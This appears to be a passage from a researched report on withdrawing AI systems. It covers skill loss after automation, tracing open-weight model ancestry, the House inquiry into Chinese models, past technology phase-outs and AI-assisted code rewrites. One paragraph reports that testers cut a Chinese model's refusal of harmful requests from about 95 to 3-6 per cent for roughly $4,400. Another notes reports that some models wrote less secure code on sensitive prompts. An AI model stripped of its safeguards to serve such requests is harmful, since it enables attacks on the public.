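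Nobody had noticed the loss of skill because the software hardly ever made a mistake. Queries from the tax office became rare, and the accountants could paste the program's answers into their replies. The program could also explain its calculations, but they seldom looked. They no longer checked the reports, though they were legally responsible for them. One accountant stopped paying attention in training sessions, since the software would apply any new rule anyway. The firm had made one employee responsible for keeping up with the rules, and that employee left soon after the software was removed. The firm encouraged the others to attend outside training but did not require it, and never tested what they knew.

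To recover their skills, the accountants opened old client files, copied the program's forms into Excel and worked out how it had reached its figures. They read the manual and the tax rules, and asked colleagues in other departments for help. The firm held workshops on sample cases, made outside courses compulsory and had the accountants write manuals. By the middle of 2017, about two years after the change, their skills were clearly improving. The firm then tried to automate some of the repetitive work again, but this time it expected the team to understand that work.

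This is one of very few direct accounts of what happens after automation is withdrawn, but it covers a single firm, and the 2018 report identified only three people who had used both systems. The researchers relied on what these people remembered and did not test their skills. The firm was also lucky that the software's maker employed people who could do the calculations by hand. The developer of a general-purpose AI model may have nobody who can do its customers' accounts.

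### Doctors with and without AI

Medicine has better measurements. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious areas on the screen. Hospitals already record the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, so researchers can compare a doctor's results with and without AI.

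In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues used records from four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of these colonoscopies before the introduction and 22.4 per cent after, a fall of about a fifth.

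After AI was introduced, the date of an examination determined whether the doctors used it, so the study shows how they performed without AI on some days while still using it on others. They may have searched less carefully out of habit, a habit they might correct within weeks if AI were removed permanently.

The study also did not include comparable centres that never adopted AI, so other changes could explain the fall. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of examinations had risen from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may miss more. Even with AI, the detection rate was 25.3 per cent, lower than before AI arrived, which suggests that something else had also changed. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats single before-and-after studies like this one as a reason to investigate, not as proof.

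A Norwegian trial did take the AI away. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations in three successive phases. They counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
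| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did measurably better or worse after AI was withdrawn than before it was introduced, once differences between doctors were taken into account. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while using AI, but the trial did not show that they kept any of the gain.

This result counts against a large and lasting loss of skill, but it does not rule out a smaller one. The experienced doctors' true rate after removal could plausibly be anywhere from about 23 to 31 per cent. The trial also excluded the smallest polyps, where AI helps a good deal. In one experiment that Sánchez reviews, AI raised detection of adenomas of 5 millimetres or less from 26.5 to 33.7 per cent. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase, and the many months of practice the group had gained by then could have hidden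 some loss. Both the Polish and the Norwegian doctors had used AI for much less time than the accountants had used their software.

### Capability debris

*AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) uses the term "capability debris" for the loss of human judgement and expertise that persists after an organisation withdraws an AI system. Managers often assume that these abilities will return once the system has gone. Frimpong's test is whether staff could competently do the original task today without the system. Evidence might come from an assessment of training gaps or from error rates when people work by hand.

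Capability debris is lost human skill, whereas procedural debris is a workflow that still assumes the system's output exists. Suppose a hospital withdraws an AI model that scores how urgently patients need treatment. If the admission form still requires the score, an administrator can clear that procedural debris in an afternoon by deleting the box. But changing the form won't help if there is also capability debris because nurses can no longer rank patients themselves.

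The distinction is useful, but the paper has no new evidence of how common or lasting the loss is. One of its two cases is a recruitment tool that Amazon abandoned because it marked down women's CVs. Frimpong concedes that no independent account shows whether the tool affected recruiters' judgement afterwards. The paper cites the accounting firm on the loss of skill after a system is removed.

### The enrichment paradox

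Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, built a mathematical model of when such a loss becomes hard to reverse. It tracks two quantities that run from 0 to 1: human capability (H), where 1 is full competence, and delegation (D), the share of tasks people hand to AI. The AI's own capability (K) stays fixed. Human capability changes over time like this:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

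The terms before the minus sign describe learning. People learn faster when they do more of the work themselves (1 − D) and when they already have some skill to build on (H), and more slowly as they approach mastery (1 − H). The small constant ε means that people with no skill can still start learning. The last term describes forgetting, which increases with delegation. The constants α and β set the speeds of learning and forgetting.

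With the paper's standard values (α = 0.05, β = 0.03, ε = 0.01), people with a capability of 0.8 gain about 0.005 per time step if they delegate a tenth of their tasks and lose about 0.021 if they delegate nine-tenths.

A second equation models delegation. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when others around them delegate. Delegating makes them less capable, which widens the gap and gives them more reason to delegate. In simulations of 100 people, a slightly better AI could leave people far less able to do without it. Their average capability stayed above 0.8 as long as the AI's was below 0.8, but it settled at 0.59 when the AI's was 0.85 and at 0.16 when the AI's was 0.90. Park and colleagues put the threshold for this drop at about 0.85, though it moved between roughly 0.82 and 0.92 when they changed other settings.

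They also simulated a rule that people must do some of their tasks without AI, with the AI's capability at 0.90:

| Tasks done without AI | Final human capability |
|---|---|
| No requirement | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

With the rule set at 20 per cent, the simulated people lose more than three-fifths of their initial capability, which was about 0.8. They keep 92 per cent more than they would with no rule, when their capability nearly collapses. The paper's introduction describes the 92 per cent figure as if people kept most of their skill.

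The model predicts a slow recovery because people need some skill to gain more. But Park and colleagues' equation does not support their claim that a society which delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. Solving the equation with the AI removed gives about 92 time steps to climb from zero to half of full capability, rather than the roughly 2,000 in the paper's supplement, because learning speeds up once people have a little skill. If people delegated everything, their capability would take about as long to fall from 0.8 to 0.05. Recovery is faster still if ε is larger, as it would be where training programmes, documents and apprenticeships survive.

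All these figures come from a model and depend on several assumptions. One is that skill keeps decaying towards zero for as long as people delegate, although most people retain something of a skill they once mastered. Another is that neither professional rules nor fear of a mistake makes anyone delegate less. Newcomers in the simulations also start with the group's average skill, so each generation starts lower than the last, which speeds up the collapse but does not cause it.

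Park and colleagues' predictions are only loosely tied to real data. They estimated the forgetting rate for each occupation from a single result. For colonoscopy they used the Polish study, whereas the Norwegian trial would have given a rate close to zero. For pilots, they used a study in which 38 per cent failed certain tasks and treated that figure as a 38 per cent loss of average skill, though a pilot who narrowly fails a task has not lost all ability to do it. They say existing evidence supports their forgetting rates but not the threshold, which they call a hypothesis. On their measure, which compares AI with experts on four professional and academic tests, GPT-4 had already reached the threshold in March 2023. Repeated tests of people in those fields could therefore show whether the predicted collapse is happening.

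### Individual skill, written procedure and newcomers

The accounting firm lost three forms of expertise, which take different amounts of time to restore. One was individual skill, lost by an accountant who had managed fixed assets before the software arrived. Someone like that can usually relearn faster than a beginner, given real cases to practise on and time to make mistakes.

The firm had also lost its written procedure, or had never had one, because the program carried out the steps. Staff could reconstruct the steps from the program's forms and manual, which reflected its fixed rules. An AI model that learned from examples has no such list of rules to recover, so its former users would have to write their own procedure with only its past answers to study.

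Another accountant had joined at about the time the software was introduced and had never learned to do the work by hand. A whole profession could end up in the same position if it stopped training newcomers. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, argues that managers see plausible output from AI, conclude that it has replaced their staff's abilities, and hire fewer beginners. Fewer people then get the supervised work through which earlier generations became experts. Rohde combines existing research, mostly on software development, and does not measure how far this has gone.

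Skill takes longest to recover when nobody new has been trained. Imagine a hospital department with 40 specialists, two of whom retire each year, in a field where training takes six years. If the department trains nobody for ten years, it has 20 specialists left. If it then resumes training, only eight of them will remain when the first trainees qualify, and this shrinking group will have had to do all the teaching. Companies preparing for the year 2000 could rehire retired COBOL programmers, but that works only while enough of them are alive and willing to return.

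AI need not have this effect on beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI later did better colonoscopies than those who trained without it, though the study covered only six doctors. The tool's design also matters. In an experiment that Park and colleagues cite, students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 17 per cent lower than others on a later exam without it, but those whose version gave hints instead of answers did no worse.

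### Skills that nobody needs again

Many skills can be lost without harm. Few people need to write in copperplate, and drivers of automatic cars get by without knowing how to change gear. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues accept that keeping up an obsolete skill wastes time that people could spend learning something more useful. Even the accounting manager who welcomed the return of his team's know-how thought automation was the future, because doing the work by hand took so long that it used up the profit. In one version of the enrichment model, people who spent the time they saved on a second skill ended up slightly more capable overall, as long as AI was good at only one of the two.

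This view holds when another tool will be available for the job, or when people could relearn the skill before its absence did much harm. An office that translates brochures can wait for its staff to improve their French, but emergency patients could be harmed while their doctors relearn how to read scans. It also fails where people are still responsible for the result, as the accountants were, because they cannot check work they don't understand.

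The skills people need depend on how much AI is withdrawn. Most Pentagon analysts who lost Claude needed to learn how another model behaved more than to relearn sorting reports by hand. If the order had covered all AI, they and everyone else who had lost the manual skill would have needed it at once, with too few people left to teach them.

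## Open-weight models, which no provider can withdraw

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in an evening because it was a hosted model. The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall weights (trained parameters) that people have already downloaded, and those copies would keep working even if the developer went bankrupt.

Copies also change as they spread. Users can fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples) or compress it to run on a cheaper computer. They can then rename it and build it into a product, and many licences allow this. Anyone enforcing an order to remove the model would have to find versions with different names and different weights from the original.

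### What the House investigation found

In April 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives began investigating American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Their Republican chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, published a 50-page report on 20 November, which they wrote partly to argue for new policies. Some of its evidence is in a classified annex that outsiders cannot check.

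Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes three companies' use of Chinese models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. One version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash, the food delivery company, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Anysphere had built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor programming tool, on a model from Moonshot AI. Anysphere sold Composer 2 under its own name, and the public learned of its origin only after an independent developer identified the underlying model.

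Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid or signed a contract with a Chinese developer, so a search of their invoices would not have revealed that they used Chinese models. National figures are just as hard to collect. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), an article on an AI news site, reports the committees' estimate that Chinese models made up 41 per cent of the past year's downloads from the leading site for open models. Downloads are a poor measure of use because one company may download the same file thousands of times, while another downloads it once and serves millions of people.

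In their foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee, the chairmen compare these models to Huawei's network equipment and DJI's drones. American police forces, farmers and power companies had bought large numbers of these cheap drones before the government restricted new foreign-made drones in December 2025. The chairmen expect the problem to be worse with AI, because tracing a model's descendants is "far harder than locating a piece of equipment".

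Anysphere's case supports their argument about tracing, but their evidence that replacement would be slow is weaker. DoorDash said it might need six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but could move most of its other uses almost immediately. Rural phone companies, by contrast, have needed more than four years to replace their Chinese equipment. DoorDash may be a favourable example because it has skilled engineers and a list of what it runs. Even so, the list covers only model families that cost at least $5,000 in computing and operation, so it could miss a small model inside an important program.

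### What the companies and their defenders say

*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) says that none of the three companies immediately answered a request for comment. They had given the committees documents and briefings, and the committees' report does not appear to accuse them of breaking any law. Airbnb's models run on servers in the United States, and the committees accept that this greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data directly to China, but they are also concerned about how the models behave. Independent researchers found, for example, that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics.

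Price is a large part of the appeal. The House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026) quotes Airbnb's description of Qwen as "fast and cheap". Brian Armstrong, who heads the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, has also publicly promoted Chinese models as a way to cut costs, according to a news report on Slashdot. Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, reports that the Business Software Alliance argued in December that companies across the economy benefit from open models. In *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), published by the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, Chinese industry experts called the lawmakers' inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers.

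The chairmen largely agree about the drawbacks of a ban. In the latest independent ranking they consulted, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. American alternatives include Nvidia's Nemotron and Meta's Muse Glimmer, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. The chairmen want the government to give developers of such models access to federal computing resources. If there were a ban and no good substitute, companies would have to choose between a weaker model and a more expensive one.

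### How a hospital loses track of a model

An invented example shows how a model's origin can disappear without anyone lying:

1. A Chinese developer publishes a base model called River on a download site, with a page that names the developer and describes the training.
2. A small company in Texas fine-tunes River on medical letters and publishes the result as ClinicNote. The site has a space for naming the parent model, but the company leaves it blank.
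3. A software vendor downloads ClinicNote, compresses it and builds it into a program that drafts discharge letters. Its engineers know that they used ClinicNote, but its brochure mentions only "our medical AI".
4. A hospital buys the program. Its inventory records the vendor's name, the product and the price.

Suppose the government now bans River. The hospital searches its inventory for the name and finds nothing. It asks the vendor, which truthfully replies that it uses a model from Texas. Only the Texan company can reveal that its model is based on River, and it may have closed or lost its records.

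The hospital could discover the connection if someone had recorded the parent model at step 2 and passed the record on at steps 3 and 4. Otherwise, it would have to trace the chain back through companies it has no contract with. British phone companies had similar trouble finding telecare alarms, but a household could at least see the alarm on the wall.

### An ingredients list for AI

In the report, under the heading "Know What Is Running", the chairmen propose both a standard for recording where models come from and an AI bill of materials, which lists the AI components in a product. Software companies already make such lists for ordinary code, so that when someone finds a flaw in a shared component, users can check whether their software contains it.

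For the hospital's program, a useful list would include:

- the name, version and developer of the model, and those of each model it descends from
- what each company changed, and with what data
- the licence
- where the model runs, and who can update it
- a hash of the weights, which is a short code calculated from the file

A buyer can use the hash to check that the file matches the list, but not to identify a parent model, because changing a single weight produces a completely different hash. The list also needs updating whenever a vendor changes the model, which can happen without a new purchase.

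Two widely used standards for software lists, CycloneDX and SPDX, already have fields for AI models, added in 2023 and 2024, but filling them in is mostly voluntary. American law has required makers of internet-connected medical devices to list the devices' software components since 2023, though a list can name a program without giving the ancestry of the model inside it. In the European Union, developers of general-purpose models must give documentation to companies that build on them. Models under a free and open licence are exempt unless they are powerful enough to pose what the law calls systemic risk. This exemption reduces paperwork for volunteers, but it also covers many of the models whose descendants are hardest to trace.

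In November, the Trump administration was considering a simpler measure that would require companies to publicly disclose their use of Chinese models. The hospital's vendor could break such a rule without knowing it.

### Testing a model's ancestry

Where records are missing, investigators can examine the model itself. Developers usually start training from random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with unrelated weights. Fine-tuning usually makes only small changes to the weights. Three weights might compare like this:

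| Model | First weight | Second weight | Third weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| River | 0.412 | −0.087 | 1.305 |
| ClinicNote | 0.415 | −0.090 | 1.301 |
| An unrelated model | −0.630 | 0.274 | 0.058 |

Models have billions of weights, so chance cannot explain a close match between two of them. In *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues used statistical tests to look for such matches among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair. Someone could try to hide a model's origin by rearranging its internal units, which reorders the weights without changing the model's answers. The researchers also designed a test to cope with such changes.

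The hospital usually cannot run these tests because its vendor keeps the weights private. It can only send the program questions and study the answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena tried this approach in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), measuring how often a model gave the same output as its suspected parent and comparing that with the agreement between unrelated models. In trials on more than 600 models, they found 80 to 90 per cent of the descendants, and 90 to 95 per cent of their identifications were correct.

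Suppose an agency has 1,000 products, 100 of which contain a descendant of a banned model. With figures in the middle of those ranges, the test would find 85 of the 100 and wrongly flag about seven of the other 900. That would be good enough to decide which vendors to question, but not to cancel contracts without further checks. Real products might also be harder to test. The models in the trials had at most 4 billion weights, far fewer than the largest models have, and a vendor's own instructions and filters can change a model's answers.

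Officials also have to decide what counts as a descendant. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published versions of Meta's Llama that it had trained on answers from its own R1 model. Their weights descend from an American model, but much of what they learned came from a Chinese one. If an American company privately trained Llama on R1's answers, comparing weights would reveal only the link to Meta's model.

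### Protection from being cut off

Users of open weights are safe from the kind of shutdown that Anthropic's customers experienced in June. A German company running a downloaded model on its own servers would have been unaffected. It could also keep the version it had tested for as long as it liked, whereas Fable's customers got back a product with a stricter filter.

This weakens the comparison with Huawei. A phone company needs spare parts and software updates from the maker of its equipment, but users can keep running a model they have downloaded without any help from its developer. The chairmen warn that a model that is cheap to adopt can become "costly to depend on", which is a fair warning about future versions. They point out that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access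 to its most advanced models. But a developer cannot switch off a version that users have already downloaded, or start charging for each use of it.

The protection is also incomplete because many companies use open-weight models through a cloud provider, which can cut them off just as Anthropic did. To be independent, a company needs either its own computers or a contract with a second provider, as well as people who can keep the model running and secure, and a small clinic may have none of these.

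### What a government could still remove

Governments have most control over what they buy. In an order dated 24 July 2026, the Department of Homeland Security told civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they had. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) notes that the order also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", lets agencies request exceptions and excludes national security systems. To comply fully, an agency would need the kind of ancestry record that the imaginary hospital lacked.

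The order does not stop private businesses or individuals from using DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). A bill from Moolenaar would go further within government by banning all foreign adversaries' AI models from federal systems, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). The November report would extend the ban to federal contract work, with a narrow waiver process, and to high-risk uses in critical infrastructure. Large contractors and power companies would probably obey, because they could lose contracts or licences.

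A government could also order download sites to delete a model. This would stop casual users and make new copies harder to find, but it wouldn't affect copies people had already downloaded. In August 2024, Runway deleted its copy of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, the largest site for open models. Other people had kept the file, and it was soon available there again under a different account. A legal ban would be stricter, but users could still share copies privately or through sites abroad.

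Controlling large computing centres would work best against the biggest models. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has about a trillion weights. Even compressed to half a byte each, they take up 500 gigabytes, about 30 times the memory of an ordinary laptop, so most users have to rent specialised servers. A government could forbid the owners of those servers to run the model, but it would have to find a way for them to check what their customers were running. A model with 8 billion weights, compressed in the same way, takes up only 4 gigabytes and runs on an ordinary laptop, so an order to computing centres would not affect it.

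Nobody can reliably recall copies on private machines, and the people most likely to keep them include those a government would most want to stop. The committees cite an assessment that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, another Chinese developer, can work out on its own how to build complete cyberattack tools. Testers cut the share of harmful requests it refused from about 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent, at an estimated cost of $4,400. A criminal who had paid for that would ignore a ban, while Airbnb would presumably comply and pay for another model. A ban could therefore substantially reduce American companies' dependence on Chinese models but do little to prevent attacks with copies that criminals already had.

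## What decided the cost, speed and completeness of each removal

No government has yet tried to remove an open-weight model from private computers, so nobody knows how long it would take. Governments or companies began the ten removals below, some of which are suspended or still under way. Costs are not adjusted for inflation.

| Case | Trigger | Substitute | Time: planned / actual | Cost: forecast / actual | Who paid | Remaining uses |
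|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded road petrol, US | Harm to health and to catalytic converters | Other sources of octane, at higher cost | No end date at first / 1973 to 1996 | $608m for 1986 / unknown | Refiners and motorists | Engines outside the ban, mainly in aircraft |
| Leaded aviation petrol, US | Harm to health | Unleaded fuels, still disputed for some engines | By end of 2030 (2032 in Alaska) / unfinished | Unknown / unknown | Unknown | On sale at about 3,200 airports |
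| CFCs, industrial countries | Ozone loss | Different for each use | Half by mid-1998 / nearly all by 1996 | Per kilogram only / total unknown | Producers, users and consumers | Old foam and equipment, feedstocks |
| Year 2000 fault, US federal agencies | Calendar | Mostly repair in place | End of 1999 / 99.9% of critical systems on time | $2.3bn / $8.34bn | Taxpayers | Date windows that expire later |
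| Huawei and ZTE, US | Suspected security risk | Other makers' equipment | One year from first payment / over four years from approval, unfinished | $1.8bn / unknown ($4.98bn approved) | The public | 73 of 126 smaller carriers' projects in June 2026 |
| Huawei 5G, Britain | Suspected security risk | Other makers' equipment | Seven and a half years / unfinished | Up to £2bn / unknown | Operators | Some older radios may stay |
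| Copper phone lines, Britain | Ageing equipment | Calls over broadband | End of 2025 / now January 2027 | Unknown / unknown | Phone and alarm companies, shares unknown | Stopgap service until 2030 |
| Claude, Pentagon | Dispute over terms of use | Rival models | Six months / about seven | Unknown / unknown | Pentagon and contractors | Unknown |
| ChatGPT, Italy | Data protection | Other tools | At once / at once, for four weeks | Unknown / unknown | OpenAI and users, shares unknown | Access by VPN |
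| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide | Suspected security risk | Older models | At once / within hours, for under three weeks | Unknown / unknown | Anthropic and customers, shares unknown | None known |

The cases can't be reliably ranked by cost because the figures measure different things. The $608 million for petrol is one year's extra refining cost, while the federal Year 2000 figure may include computers that agencies would have bought anyway. The two Huawei figures also cover different things.

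Suppose a carrier spends $160,000 on new equipment for a mast when the old equipment is halfway through its life. The American programme would count the whole $160,000, while the British forecast would count about half because it leaves out normal renewals.

None of the figures includes the effect of higher prices on the rest of the economy. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) cites economic models in which the long-run cost of regulation to society is 30 to 50 per cent higher than what companies spend on complying. Unknown costs, such as the Pentagon's, may also be large.

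### Five explanations

Five things might explain why some removals went better than others: a ready substitute, few points of control, a firm deadline, money paid in advance and a good dependency map. Each explanation fits several cases in the table but fits at least one very badly.

The availability of a substitute helps explain how the Pentagon replaced Claude in about seven months. This explanation fits the American telecom programme worst, because most carriers missed the deadline even though other manufacturers were already selling network equipment when Congress acted. A carrier can't use a new radio until a crew has mounted it on the mast, connected it and tested it.

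An order takes effect fastest when few people have to carry it out, as Anthropic's customers found in June. Britain's copper network also has a single main point of control, since BT can close its own exchanges, but BT has still postponed the switch-off by 13 months because of customers' alarms and other equipment it knew little about. Central control makes it faster to cut off a supply but does little to shorten the time users need to prepare.

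The effect of deadlines is harder to test, because people tend to call a deadline firm once someone has met it. Only the Year 2000 deadline was impossible to extend, and federal agencies met it for almost all their critical systems. The Pentagon case is the worst fit with the idea that firm deadlines get removals finished. Officials there moved the date twice, and some staff delayed in the hope of a settlement, but the department reportedly finished within a week of the final deadline.

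Lack of money delayed America's rural carriers, but a year after the smaller carriers got full funding, they had finished only 42 per cent of their projects. Advance funding explains least about the CFC phase-out in industrial countries, where companies mostly paid for their own conversion and finished ahead of the treaty's original schedule. Advance payment matters most when those who must do the work cannot borrow the money or would gain nothing by spending it.

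A good record of what depended on what made the Year 2000 repairs possible, and the lack of one endangered telecare users. Aviation fuel is the exception, because regulators have a fairly good record of which aircraft depend on leaded petrol, but pilots, airports and manufacturers still disagree about who should bear the risk of changing fuel. Each aircraft's certificate specifies the fuel it may use, which gives regulators a better record than most hospitals have of their dependence on AI.

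The five explanations work better together, as conditions that must all be met. The condition that takes longest to meet determines how fast the removal goes. American carriers, for example, waited first for money and then for parts, crews and permits. Ten cases are too few to show how much each condition matters, especially because they also differ in size, country and the strength of the opposition.

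The completeness of a removal depended partly on whether users had to keep buying the product. Drivers had to refill their tanks, so leaded petrol disappeared from the roads soon after filling stations stopped selling it. The CFCs in a building's insulation need no new supply, so ending sales does not remove them. Users of a hosted model rely on continued supply, as drivers did, while a downloaded model is more like the insulation.

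### Why cost forecasts missed in opposite directions

Cost forecasts for the removal of CFCs have a reputation for being far too high. An article in The American Prospect lists CFCs among a dozen regulatory cases and concludes that the first estimate was at least double the actual cost in all but one. Its discussion of CFCs starts from a 1988 estimate.

Hammitt found overestimates for CFC-11 and CFC-12 in forecasts from May 1986, before the treaty. The forecasts from August 1988, eleven months after governments adopted the treaty, appear to have been too low. The well-known overestimate therefore applies only to the early forecasts and to some of the chemicals.

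Harrington and colleagues compared forecasts with later costs for 25 environmental and workplace rules, and found that the forecast total cost was too high for 12 and too low for six. Some totals were too high because a rule reduced pollution less than expected, so companies had less to pay for.

Forecasters consistently overestimated the cost of each unit of reduction when a rule used economic incentives, such as tradable rights. The American lead limits used such incentives, and the ozone treaty also allowed the cheapest cuts to come first. Companies could then find savings that no forecaster had thought of.

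A run of high forecasts does not prove that forecasters are biased, according to *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*. If one forecast is double the true cost and another is half of it, the errors are equal in proportion, but the average ratio of forecast to cost is 1.25, which can be mistaken for a tendency to overestimate.

The early cost figures for removing Chinese equipment from American telecom networks were much too low. Congress at first authorised only $1 billion, according to Telecompetitor. The FCC then estimated the cost at $1.8 billion from a 2020 survey, including about $1.6 billion for carriers that appeared to qualify for help. Nextgov's *FCC Estimates Replacing Chinese Telecom Equipment Will Cost at Least $1.6 Billion* (2020) reported that the amount could rise, because the estimate relied on companies volunteering that they had the equipment.

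Congress later raised the programme's limit on carrier size from two million customers to ten million and admitted some schools and libraries, according to a 2021 FCC order. The higher limit accounts for little of the increase. The original $1.9 billion covered 39.5 per cent of the costs of carriers with two million customers or fewer, so their costs alone must have been nearly $4.8 billion, about three times what the survey had found for carriers of that size. Most of the gap must have come from companies or work missing from the survey, or from higher prices.

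Fraud seems to explain little of it, since the FCC has judged fewer than one in a thousand payments improper. Carriers have also reported that prices have risen since they applied.

The most likely reason the errors ran in opposite directions is that different parties were paying. Harrington and colleagues point out that companies facing a bill complain publicly if a regulator underestimates it. When the public pays, the agency and the recipients both want the programme to go ahead, and neither gains by drawing attention to rising costs. Regulation that is also public investment, such as cleaning up toxic waste, therefore tends to cost more than forecast. The telecom programme is of this kind, as were the federal Year 2000 repairs, which also overran.

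Harrington and colleagues ask why new technology often makes regulation cheaper but doesn't do the same for public projects. The telecom rules suggest part of an answer. A manufacturer that found a cheap way to stop using CFCs kept the savings, whereas the FCC reimburses a carrier's reasonable costs after comparing its claims with a catalogue of normal prices. The catalogue discourages overcharging, but the carrier earns nothing by finding a way to need fewer radios. Carriers also had less room to invent cheaper methods, because each mast needed new equipment and a crew to install it.

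Public payment may not fully explain why the early telecom and Year 2000 forecasts were too low. Officials made them before anyone had a full inventory, and an incomplete inventory would make a forecast too low no matter who paid. The table doesn't show how much each factor contributed. Anyone given a forecast for removing an AI system should ask who will pay and whether the forecasters had finished looking for its uses.

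### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

CFCs had half a dozen main uses, and the treaty's panels could bring together engineers who understood each one. No panel could cover every use of AI, because a single model may draft letters, check invoices and write software in the same office without its provider knowing about any of these jobs.

Uses of AI also change from month to month, so a dependency map goes out of date quickly. If an organisation takes a year to list its 1,000 uses of AI at a steady pace, and 5 per cent of them change each month, about 230 of the entries will be wrong by the time it finishes. Federal agencies had a similar amount of searching to do before 2000, but many of their programs had hardly changed for years.

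If only one country gave up AI, its rivals would gain, and its companies and armed forces could be at a serious disadvantage. Giving up leaded petrol cost a country's industries little. The ozone treaty's trade rules discouraged countries from staying outside it, and customs officers can check compliance by testing the gas in a refrigerator. A similar trade rule for AI would be much harder to enforce, because a translated contract or a piece of software may carry no sign that AI produced it.

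The largest difference is that a ban on all AI would leave no substitute, since it would also remove the rival models that replaced Claude at the Pentagon.

Two things make AI easier to remove than most of the older technologies. A few companies can switch off the hosted models that most people use. Moving software from one system to another used to be among the slowest parts of a migration, and AI agents have made it much cheaper.

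### Two large programs rewritten in 2026

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript software. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, moved it from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose safety checks catch many of the memory errors that had been making it crash. Stephen Toub, an engineer at Microsoft, led a similar move to Rust for the program that runs GitHub's Copilot agent. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes a rewrite of this size as unaffordable before AI agents.

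| | Bun | GitHub Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 535,496 lines of Zig | More than 800,000 lines of new Rust |
| Time | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks |
| AI cost | About $165,000 at public prices | About $120,000 |
| Human work | Sumner, supervising about 64 agents at a time | About three weeks of Toub's time, plus work by colleagues |
| Estimate without agents | Three engineers for about a year | A whole team for a year or two |

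*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives the Bun figures, and *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) gives most of those for Copilot. Sumner works for Anthropic and used its Fable 5 model before release, so he had a stake in the result. The AI cost about 31 cents per line of Bun's old code and 15 cents per line of Copilot's new runtime. Many managers of Year 2000 projects had budgeted a dollar a line, before inflation, but that included staff time, which the AI figures leave out.

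Sumner spent about three hours working out a translation guide with Claude and tried it on three files before starting on all 1,448. One agent translated each file, and two others, which saw only the changes, looked for mistakes. The agents then had to make the new version pass Bun's existing tests, which contain more than a million checks. The tests were written in a different language from Bun, so they worked unchanged on the new version. Two days after the first full run on the test servers, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. The finished rewrite introduced 19 known faults, and the team has since fixed them all.

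GitHub rewrote its Copilot runtime in Rust one component at a time, issuing 135 releases along the way. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) counts 128 sets of changes. Jovanović argues in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (2026) that the headline claim that one engineer did the rewrite is true only in a narrow sense, because teammates reviewed the work and connected it to other software. No human read all the new code.

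Both programs were good candidates for this treatment. *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* lists what another team would need: a motivated engineer who knows the program well, a very thorough set of tests and a willingness to spend heavily without knowing how well it will work. Many older systems in government and finance lack the first two. *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* calls it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI can modernise programs of several million lines in months. Bun and Copilot show that such speed is possible at a somewhat smaller scale, but they provide little evidence about a benefits system that nobody has documented or tested properly.

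### Replacing one model, and doing without any

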